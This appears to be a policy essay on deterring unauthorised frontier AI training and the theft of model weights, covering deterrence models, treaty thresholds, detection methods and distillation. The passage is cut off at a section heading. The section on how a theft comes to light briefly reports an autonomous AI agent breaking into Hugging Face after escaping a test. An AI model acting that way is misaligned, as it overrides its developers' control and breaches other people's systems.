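# Deterring unauthorised frontier AI training and the theft of model weights

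## What a deterrent threat is, and the two acts it would prevent

Deterrence is the attempt to keep someone from doing something by making the likely harm to them look greater than the benefit. Governments have long used it to prevent invasion, and legislators to prevent crime. More recently, researchers and industry figures have proposed it for two acts in AI development: training a model at the limit of what is currently possible where some authority has forbidden it, and stealing someone else's trained model. The proposed penalties range from economic sanctions and the loss of computer chips to sabotage and, at the extreme, military attack. The enforcer is the party that declares the penalty, and the violator is the party that commits the forbidden act.

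### Training a model and taking one

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is noise. During training, computer chips run examples through the function, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The chips repeat this over trillions of fragments of text. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the chips adjust the weights to make whatever led to success more likely.

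A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as the best of its time. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The work is too much for one machine, so they spread it across many chips that continually exchange results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) puts the present requirement at many thousands of advanced chips. (Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to such training.) A run of this size lasts weeks or months and needs large sites with enough power and cooling.

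Training produces a file of the model's weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. That would fit on a portable drive, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than five hours. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own chips without the developer's knowledge, and can retrain it to remove the refusals and other safeguards the developer built in.

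Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends the model a large number of questions, as a customer might, and trains its own model on the answers. The copy has different weights and usually reproduces the original only in part, and the copier still needs chips and engineers to train it. A thief who takes the weights gets the exact original without that training. Theft and distillation also require different defences, because a developer can lock away the weights but has to show its model's answers to paying customers.

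### How a threat works

*Beyond deterrence* (2023) gives the traditional definition of deterrence as dissuading an aggressor on the ground that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. There are two kinds, whose names go back to Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who wrote on nuclear strategy around 1960. Deterrence by punishment threatens a cost after the act, as when a government promises sanctions against any company caught with stolen weights. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a developer guards its servers so well that a thief expects to leave with nothing.

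*Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, by Yamashita, summarises Snyder's comparison of how punishment and denial look to the party under threat. Punishment would do heavy damage that is hard to calculate, but the enforcer is comparatively unlikely to inflict it because the other side may hit back. The damage from denial is lighter, easier to estimate and much more certain. Snyder had nuclear retaliation in mind for punishment, so the contrast is weaker for a penalty such as sanctions. He also held that the two can't be separated absolutely. If a data centre is sabotaged, for example, the owner loses both the building, which is a punishment, and the model in training there, which is denial.

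Most deterrent threats depend on a red line, a publicly declared limit with a penalty threatened for crossing it. They also depend on credibility, the would-be violator's estimate of the chance that the enforcer would carry out the penalty. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. The troops were the same in both cases, but the French doubted that an American government would still want to fight when the time came, given the losses it would then face.

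Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, traced the doubt about whether a threat will be carried out to incentives. If a shopkeeper warns that he will cut his prices when a competitor does, and he would do so anyway, the warning merely informs the competitor. The harder case is a threat that the side making it would have no reason to carry out, before or after the forbidden act. Massive retaliation against a small encroachment was Schelling's example. Retaliating would hurt both sides, and the encroachment would already have happened. The threat benefits the side making it only as long as it prevents the act and so never has to be carried out. A clever opponent can see this and may go ahead.

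This is a commitment problem, in which others doubt a promise or threat because whoever made it will have reason not to carry it out when the time comes. Schelling's remedy was to change one's own incentives publicly and in advance, for instance by staking one's reputation, so that backing down would be worse than following through. This creates the danger of a commitment trap, examined in later sections, in which a party whose threat has failed to deter is still under pressure to act against its own interest.

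In Schelling's view, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the enforcer more than the violator. Pedestrians who step out against the lights stop trucks, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more. The driver only has to believe that the pedestrian will keep walking, and to prefer braking to a collision.

### The condition for deterrence

Schelling complained that criminal lawyers had relied on deterrence for generations without a proper theory of it. He said such a theory would need to cover, among other things, the profitability of the crime, the chance of catching and convicting the criminal, the size of the penalty and society's resolve to impose it. Those elements are enough for a simple model.

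Let B be the violator's gain from the forbidden act and L the loss that the penalty would inflict. Let p be the chance that the enforcer detects the act and can say who did it, and q the chance that it then carries out the penalty. All of these are the violator's own estimates, and q is credibility in the sense given above. A violator who complies gains and loses nothing. One who goes ahead can expect B minus p × q × L. Punishment therefore deters when

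p × q × L > B.

Some penalties also take the gain away. The violator then keeps B only if no penalty falls, and the condition becomes

p × q × (L + B) > B.

The second condition is close to a standard formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita quotes. George's formula is p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the chance of retaliation and C and R are the aggressor's costs and risks. Rearranging the second condition gives p × q × L > (1 − p × q) × B, which is George's formula with his single probability split into detection and will. The split matters for AI because either can fail without the other. An enforcer may be ready to punish a theft but never notice it, or may see a forbidden training run by satellite and decide to do nothing.

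If B = 100, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, a violator has a 0.3 chance of being penalised. To deter the violation, the penalty must exceed about 333 if the violator keeps its gain, or about 233 if the penalty also removes the gain. These figures and the variations below are illustrative; no one has measured these quantities for any real case.

| Case (B = 100 throughout) | p | q | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain | Penalty needed if the gain is lost too |
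|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 333 | 233 |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 222 | 122 |
| Worse detection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 667 | 567 |
| Doubtful will | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1,667 | 1,567 |

An enforcer with little credibility might try to compensate with a larger penalty. Schelling allowed that no threat is too large, since a threat that succeeds is never carried out, unless it is so large that nobody believes it. In the model, q can fall as L rises, and if doubling the penalty halves the chance that anyone would impose it, the enforcer gains nothing. A threat to bomb a data centre is therefore not obviously stronger than a threat to cut off its chip supply, even though the bombing would do more harm.

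Compliance also has to be safe. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies, now often called assurance. Suppose there is a chance r that the enforcer punishes a complying party anyway, by mistake or because it wanted a pretext. Where the violator would keep its gain, deterrence depends on how much violating raises the risk of punishment, and the condition becomes (p × q − r) × L > B. With r at 0.1, the penalty in the starting case has to exceed 500 instead of 333. With r at 0.3, no penalty deters, because the threatened party is as likely to be punished for complying as for violating.

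Denial works on the other side of the inequality by lowering the attacker's expected gain. The encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory* multiplies the attacker's benefit by the chance that the act succeeds. If good security cuts a thief's chance of success to one half, the expected gain falls from 100 to 50. The penalty needed to deter the thief then falls from 333 to about 167, provided the enforcer is as likely to punish a failed attempt as a successful one.

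The model's most serious weakness when applied to AI is probably that B may be very large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole possession of AI far beyond human ability could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and leave its rivals at its mercy. A government that believes this may see so much to gain from winning, or to lose from coming second, that ordinary penalties hardly affect its decision. The required penalty rises in proportion to B, so sanctions that would deter a profit-seeking company may not deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake.

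### Stopping a run and punishing a theft

An enforcer has time to stop a forbidden training run, because for most of the run the violator has spent a great deal but does not yet have the model it wanted. An enforcer that finds the run in its second month can still cut the power, disable the chips or corrupt the computation, and the violator then loses the gain on top of any other penalty. The second condition therefore applies. Barnett and Scher judge that rivals can probably detect and sabotage such projects today because the projects use so many chips, but they warn that this could change.

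Interruption alone is a weak deterrent, however. If an interrupted violator loses nothing (L = 0), the second condition can never hold, because the violator breaks even when detection and response are both certain and expects to gain when either is in doubt. In practice, an interrupted violator does lose the money and months already spent and any chips destroyed, and these count towards L. Interruption may also leave the violator with part of the gain, because developers save copies of the weights at intervals and can resume elsewhere from any copy that survives. Once the run is finished, the enforcer can no longer interrupt it and has to deal with a file of trained weights instead.

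Theft puts the enforcer in that position from the start. The copying may be over before anyone notices it, and the owner still has its file, so nothing is visibly missing. Even prompt discovery comes too late to undo the theft, because a court can order the thief to delete the weights but nobody can verify that every copy is gone. The violator keeps its gain and the first condition applies, probably with a lower p, since the enforcer has to establish who committed the theft as well as that it happened. Suppose the probability of detection is 0.9 for the run and 0.3 for the theft, with the same gain and the same resolve. On the figures in the table, the enforcer then needs a penalty of 122 against the run and 667 against the theft, more than five times as much.

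The thief's gain from stolen weights, B, can still fall after the theft. The thief needs chips to run the model at any significant scale, and the enforcer may be able to withhold them. The model also loses value as better ones appear, though neither of these effects makes the weights secret again.

The two acts also differ in q, and so in whether the enforcer would carry out the penalty at all. Halting a run immediately benefits the enforcer by preventing a dangerous or rival model from being created. The enforcer may therefore have a reason to act even if it had made no threat, provided that the risk of retaliation is tolerable. Punishing a completed theft recovers nothing, and the sanctions or confrontation also harm the enforcer, whose main benefit is the effect on the next thief. A threat to punish theft is therefore much closer to Schelling's hard case, in which whoever made the threat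 has no immediate incentive to carry it out.

This may be why proposals often treat the two acts differently. Hendrycks and colleagues would deter rival states from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They fear that model weights could reach terrorists and other rogue actors, and to prevent this they rely mainly on denial through better information security.

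### Three senses of "unauthorised"

A training run or a copy of model weights may be unauthorised because a treaty or a country's law forbids it, or simply because a rival state has announced that it will not tolerate it.

Under a treaty, the violator's own government has accepted the limit, and a breach gives the other parties a recognised grievance. There appears to be no binding international limit on AI training as of December 2026. Governments have agreed to talk about AI in general. The White House and the Chinese State Council, both of which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, announced a dialogue in September to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither of the quoted passages mentions a limit on anyone's training. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part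 in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the point. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

Talks in Geneva that month on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. The participants did not commit to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and the talks concerned the use of weapons, not the training of models. Some lawyers and researchers want far more. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urges international legal efforts to regulate AI, and several groups have drafted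 treaties with penalties attached. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted by VOA.

National law covers the two acts unevenly. Stealing weights is usually illegal, because many countries already make it a crime to break into a computer or steal a trade secret, whatever the file contains. These laws are harder to enforce when the thief works for a foreign government, because courts in the victim's country can reach only the people they can arrest and the assets they can seize. Training is not generally prohibited, so a company with its own chips and data may ordinarily train what it likes, subject in some places to safety and disclosure duties. A legislature could restrict training. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and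 ban artificial superintelligence, but such a law would bind only those within American jurisdiction.

The remaining sense, a rival's declaration, is the only one that now readily applies to a major power's frontier training run. The violator has broken no promise. Its run may be lawful at home, and its own government may be paying for it, while the state that issued the threat may be training similar models itself. Other countries could well regard the penalty as plain aggression, which would make it more damaging to the enforcer and so lower q. The violator also has reason to doubt that complying would keep it safe, because no agreed text defines compliance. MAIM rests on a declaration of this sort, directed at "destabilizing" AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have ambiguous requirements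 and no purely technical fix.

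## Defining a forbidden training run and detecting it

An enforcer that threatens to punish training runs has to say which ones it means. It can limit the amount of computation, the size of the chip cluster or the abilities of the finished model, or it can reserve the right to judge that a project is "destabilising". The choice affects its chance of catching violators, because outsiders can count buildings and chips more easily than measure a model's abilities or its owner's intentions.

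### Four ways to draw the line

The most detailed numerical limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The draft sets three thresholds, all measured in FLOP.

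| Threshold | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run |
| Strict post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| Monitored | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need advance reporting and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |

Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so the draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. The draft also caps post-training because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their weights are public. Nobody can recall those weights, but a treaty can limit how much further anyone develops them.

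The strict cap is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its parties already had, so they had to scrap dozens of warships.

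Outsiders can't see how many FLOP a training run uses, so the draft also restricts equipment. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on the same task. The draft would require all covered clusters to be in declared facilities that are open to monitoring.

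The cluster limit supports the FLOP caps by making a large unmonitored run too slow. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they would reach the monitored threshold in a week and the strict threshold in two years, but chips rarely run at full speed, so both would take longer. The cluster limit protects the post-training cap less, because the same chips could reach it in about ten weeks.

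Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors can't test capabilities until there is a model to test, and by then much of the time for interrupting the run has passed. They could test intermediate copies during a long run, as the draft provides, but only where they have access. The tests are also immature. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of verification methods judges that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

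The MAIM proposal relies on the fourth approach, a judgement that a rival's project is destabilising. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) narrows this to one activity, intelligence recursion, which it defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development". It distinguishes this from today's practice of using AI to assist human researchers. The change from one to the other would be hard to detect because a company could make it gradually, in the same buildings and on the same chips, with no outward sign. The draft treaty avoids having to judge intentions by presuming that any unauthorised run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

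The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose capability like AI. It argues that states compete over AI's inputs, including chips, factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for that kind of competition. The objection is strongest inside data centres, where the same chips can serve ordinary customers one week and carry out a forbidden run the next. It is weaker against controls on the chips themselves, because very few companies can make them.

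### Why a fixed cap permits more each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues put the saving at a factor of three each year, a historical average from a 2024 analysis by Ho and others. If that rate continues, a run at the strict cap t years after the treaty is signed would match the ability of a 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP run using the methods available at signature. A lawful run could then match one at nine times the original cap after two years, and 81 times after four.

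To hold capability steady, the parties would have to keep cutting the limits. After two years, the strict cap would need to be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two. After three years, the cluster limit would be less than one H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

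Progress also comes in jumps. On the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that models can also gain new capabilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer. He still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, as a warning sign that will need replacing.

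The draft treaty deals with drift by banning much of the research that causes it and by letting the coalition revise the thresholds. If delay posed a security risk, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change after that would require the agreement of both the United States and China. A state that has only declared a red line has no such procedure. If it leaves the line alone, the line allows more capable models each year. If it lowers the line, runs it tolerated last year become violations even though the other side has changed nothing.

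### Small steps and vague lines

A violator can test a precise limit by going slightly over it. Suppose a developer uses 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% above the strict cap. The gain from the extra 10% is small, but so is the chance that anyone would impose sanctions or sabotage a data centre over it. If the enforcer only protests, others may take the new figure as the real limit and add another 10%. Strategists call these repeated small violations salami tactics. After 25 such steps, runs are more than ten times the original cap, though no single violation seemed to justify the penalty.

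Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague line can deter better than a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival appears willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" constrain people well enough, while tax law, which avoids such terms, is unusually fragile. They accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) as an example. They prefer to start with some ambiguity and clarify it through continuing talks.

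Both analogies are weaker than they look. Rivals may have left the American power grid alone for many reasons, and everyone would notice a grid collapse, whereas a training run can finish without anyone outside knowing. "Reasonable" works in law because a court that both sides must obey decides what it means, but there is no such court for the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they avoid disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. With a numerical limit, a state also knows what it has to do to be safe. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that, where other communication has failed, an early act of escalation may signal that a line has been crossed. In that case, a state could learn where the line was only by suffering the first penalty.

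A numerical threshold also constrains the enforcer. Once a rival has publicly exceeded it, the enforcer can't easily pretend otherwise, and has to carry out its threat or be seen to back down. With a vague threshold, the enforcer can avoid this commitment trap by deciding that the run didn't count, but a rival who knows this has less reason to believe the threat.

### What each detection method can show

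*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden run or an undeclared data centre, grouped by how much cooperation they need. A state can use the first group, "national technical means" (a term from arms control), on its own. Access-dependent methods need permission from the suspected state. Hardware-dependent methods need an agreement on how manufacturers build the chips.

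| Class | Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Satellite and aerial imaging | Large buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat | States already use it to monitor other activities |
| National | Whistleblowers | Hidden sites or forbidden runs known to insiders | Established in other fields |
| National | Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster, and a rough estimate of its computation | Exists, but little work connects it to training |
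| National | Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | The United States already monitors chip exports |
| National | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Established in other fields |
| Access | Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, and what they ran if they keep reliable logs | Expertise exists, agreed standards do not |
| Access | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and with what features | Expertise exists, agreed standards do not |
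| Access | Developer inspections | Code, training records and staff accounts | Expertise exists, agreed standards do not |
| Hardware | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Needs hardware research |
| Hardware | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Needs hardware and software research |

A determined state could try to evade any one of these methods, so Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several whose weaknesses differ.

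Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that. At full rated speed, such a site would need nearly four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives an enforcer time to notice and act. But the same site would pass the draft treaty's strict cap in a little over a day. The treaty's cluster limit is also 625 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The lower the parties set their limits, whether for safety or to keep up with better algorithms, the less they can rely on satellites to enforce them.

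Other records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Epoch had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. However, it looked only for large facilities and used public sources, and intelligence agencies presumably know more.

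National means are also poor at showing what a known data centre is computing. Heat and power use may reveal that thousands of chips are busy, but the chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are of limited use against software-level violations. To learn what the chips are doing, an enforcer needs an informant, a successful spy or permission to enter the data centre.

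If governments agreed to inspections, inspectors could, in MIRI's judgement, count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. A suspected state can refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the parties to a treaty could treat a refusal as a violation in itself and presume that it hides a worse one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without a treaty, a refusal proves very little, since most governments would turn a rival's inspectors away from their best laboratories anyway.

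Hardware methods could provide the most detail but are the least ready. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, examine security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. All of these could check a declared training run without revealing the developer's secrets, but they expect that cheats could get round them until research makes substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could be used with much less preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates of what hardware verification between states would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible.

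Koopmanschap and Barten compare the tasks of keeping known sites compliant, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits tighten. Known sites can be shut down as a last resort, and new chips pass through a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing them. But there are many more small sites, and they look like ordinary buildings. Scher and Lisa Thiergart add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that developers are likely to get better at combining chips in separate places for one run. This makes it hard to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips.

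Most of these detection methods depend on an agreement. A state that has only declared a red line can use the first five methods in the table, along with the rest of its intelligence services. It can probably find a rival's largest data centres, but it will often have to guess what happens inside them.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an enforcer watches 10,000 suspect sites, 100 of which are in violation. Its methods catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites. It would get 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for AI. But whenever violations are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms, because most sites are innocent.

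An alarm of this quality is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, who would visit 585 sites instead of 10,000 and still find nine-tenths of the violations. It is a poor basis for a severe penalty. An enforcer that bombed or sabotaged every flagged site would hit between five and six innocent sites for each real violator. On a simple comparison of benefits and harms, this is worthwhile only if stopping one violation does more than 5.5 times as much good as hitting one innocent site does harm. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when the stakes are highest, because a government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent dominance could well decide that this condition is met.

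If the enforcer runs a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, about 77% of the sites that fail both are real violators. A third such test raises the share to 98%, but the three tests together catch only 73 of the original 100 violations, and the forbidden runs continue while the enforcer checks. Real tests are also seldom independent. For example, satellite images and power records could both make an ordinary cloud computing centre look like a training site.

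False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make compliance less safe. Suppose the enforcer punishes a state whenever any of its sites raises an alarm. A compliant state with 20 sites has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Breaking the rules at one site raises its chance of punishment to 96%, an increase of only 32 percentage points. If the violation is worth 100 to the state, and it keeps that gain even when punished, the penalty has to exceed about 312 to deter it. With 100 sites, the compliant state has a 99.4% chance of punishment, and a violation adds about half a percentage point, so the penalty would have to be nearly 19,000. A large AI power facing an enforcer this quick to punish would have almost no reason to comply.

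### Can anyone observe progress towards superintelligence?

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM fails on this point because the United States and China can't observe each other's progress well enough to know when to intervene. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and launch an attack. It might also miss a new model design that puts China decisively ahead.

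He gives four reasons. First, the visible signs (computation, chips and data centres) may not track progress, since new algorithms or more efficient learning can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors. Second, progress may come too fast for a rival to detect, interpret and respond to it. Third, development is spread over many laboratories and sites, which makes it harder for intelligence services to monitor. Fourth, the spying that MAIM depends on can itself provoke a crisis, because a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal from it too.

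Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They expect states to spy on each other and consider sabotage in either case, and say MAIM would add agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and, eventually, verification. In response to a separate worry that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, they say most projections allow months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

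This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks dropping MAIM would remove the problem. But it doesn't show that deterrence would work, because even if the race is dangerous without MAIM, the two sides may still be unable to detect each other's violations. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw the red line at AI systems doing research without human direction. This is harder to detect because it depends on software and working practices inside a laboratory, where national means of detection are weakest. Arnold's case is less persuasive for very large training runs, which need sites that satellites can find. He treats the problem as fixable, and calls for more indicators and clearer thresholds for action.

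### How much certainty arms control has required

Past arms agreements never offered certainty, and governments argued over how much doubt to accept. Daley's main example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing on-site inspections, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements, not technical calculations. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept, knowing that inspectors could also spy.

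The two sides also had other differences, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks. Monitoring has improved much since then. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, describes an international network of about 300 stations that detect sound waves and airborne particles from explosions. Yet the comprehensive ban negotiated in the 1990s has not entered into force.

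If AI followed the same pattern, governments would first agree to limit the very large training runs they can monitor from outside, and would leave out smaller ones. But training runs are harder to monitor than nuclear tests because they produce no comparable shock and the same equipment has lawful uses. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting rough equality. A state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has little reason to accept monitoring.

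Daley also doubts that better instruments would settle the argument. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict what inspectors can see. The restriction leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and these increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden run from power and network records can also reveal a laboratory's schedule and a country's reserves of computing power. To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that both sides test in advance what each monitoring system detects and what else it reveals, and state openly how much doubt remains.

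Detection must also come early enough to interrupt a run. Daley therefore proposes checks during training, backed by a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and by penalties that could begin with additional inspections.

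## Detecting the theft of weights and proving who did it

A large training run occupies buildings that satellites can find, but a theft of weights may leave no trace outside the owner's computers. The owner has to notice that someone copied the file, and then investigators have to establish who did it and for whom. In the earlier simple model of deterrence, p is the probability that both steps succeed. If owners notice half of all thefts, and investigators name the right thief in 60% of those cases, p is 0.3.

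### How a theft comes to light

An owner may find signs of an intrusion, such as an unexplained login, malicious software or a large flow of data to an unknown address. Frontier models take up terabytes, and in *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor.

Computer logs can prove that someone broke in, and sometimes that they took the weights. They are weaker evidence of who did it, because attackers use other people's machines and other groups' tools. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its co-founder said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. OpenAI itself publicly confirmed the suspicion when it disclosed that its models had escaped a test.

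Victims can also blame the damage from a cyberattack on something else entirely. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, engineering mistakes and domestic sabotage until European security researchers found the worm.

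A colleague, a defector or the company's own download records may expose an insider. Investigators then usually have a named person and a list of what that person took. This evidence doesn't show whom the insider was working for, since someone who copies files may be spying for a government, starting a company or looking for a buyer.

The owner may also notice that a rival's new model resembles its own. Similar answers are weak evidence of theft, because both developers may have trained on the same public text, or one may have trained on the other's outputs. The weights are much better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have different weights even if they behave alike, while a lightly retrained copy stays close to the original. If the rival publishes its weights, the owner can compare the two files directly. If the rival keeps them on its own servers,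 the owner can only test the model by prompting it, for instance with unusual prompts that it had trained its own model to answer in a distinctive way. Even a perfect match shows only that the rival has the weights, which it could have bought from the thief.

### Copied weights, stolen know-how and distillation

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks appear to have started with people who had legitimate access to the files, not with foreign hackers. As of December 2026, no leading laboratory seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of its frontier weights. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because thefts can go unnoticed, and a company or government that discovers one may keep it secret.

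Trade secrets include chip designs, source code and training methods. In the best-documented AI case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because there is no single file to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Know-how is also harder to trace, since a rival using a stolen training method may plausibly claim it discovered the method independently.

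Most of the public accusations concern distillation. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that as early as 2024 Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary customers until someone linked them.

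In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of targeting American AI models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and explained how the companies disguised their requests, using resellers that remove identifying data and a grey market of relay services. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

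Because access to AI models is resold, a laboratory can see that an account is harvesting answers and still not know who is paying for them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a committee report that found vendors openly selling access to Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The top listings showed 50,000 transactions.

Distillation also differs from theft in law. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, states that distillation is not illegal. American officials have warned that some of it may amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting where it involved such theft. An enforcer that threatens to punish "stealing AI" therefore has to say whether that includes distillation, which accounts for almost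 all of the many violations publicly alleged so far.

### Security as denial

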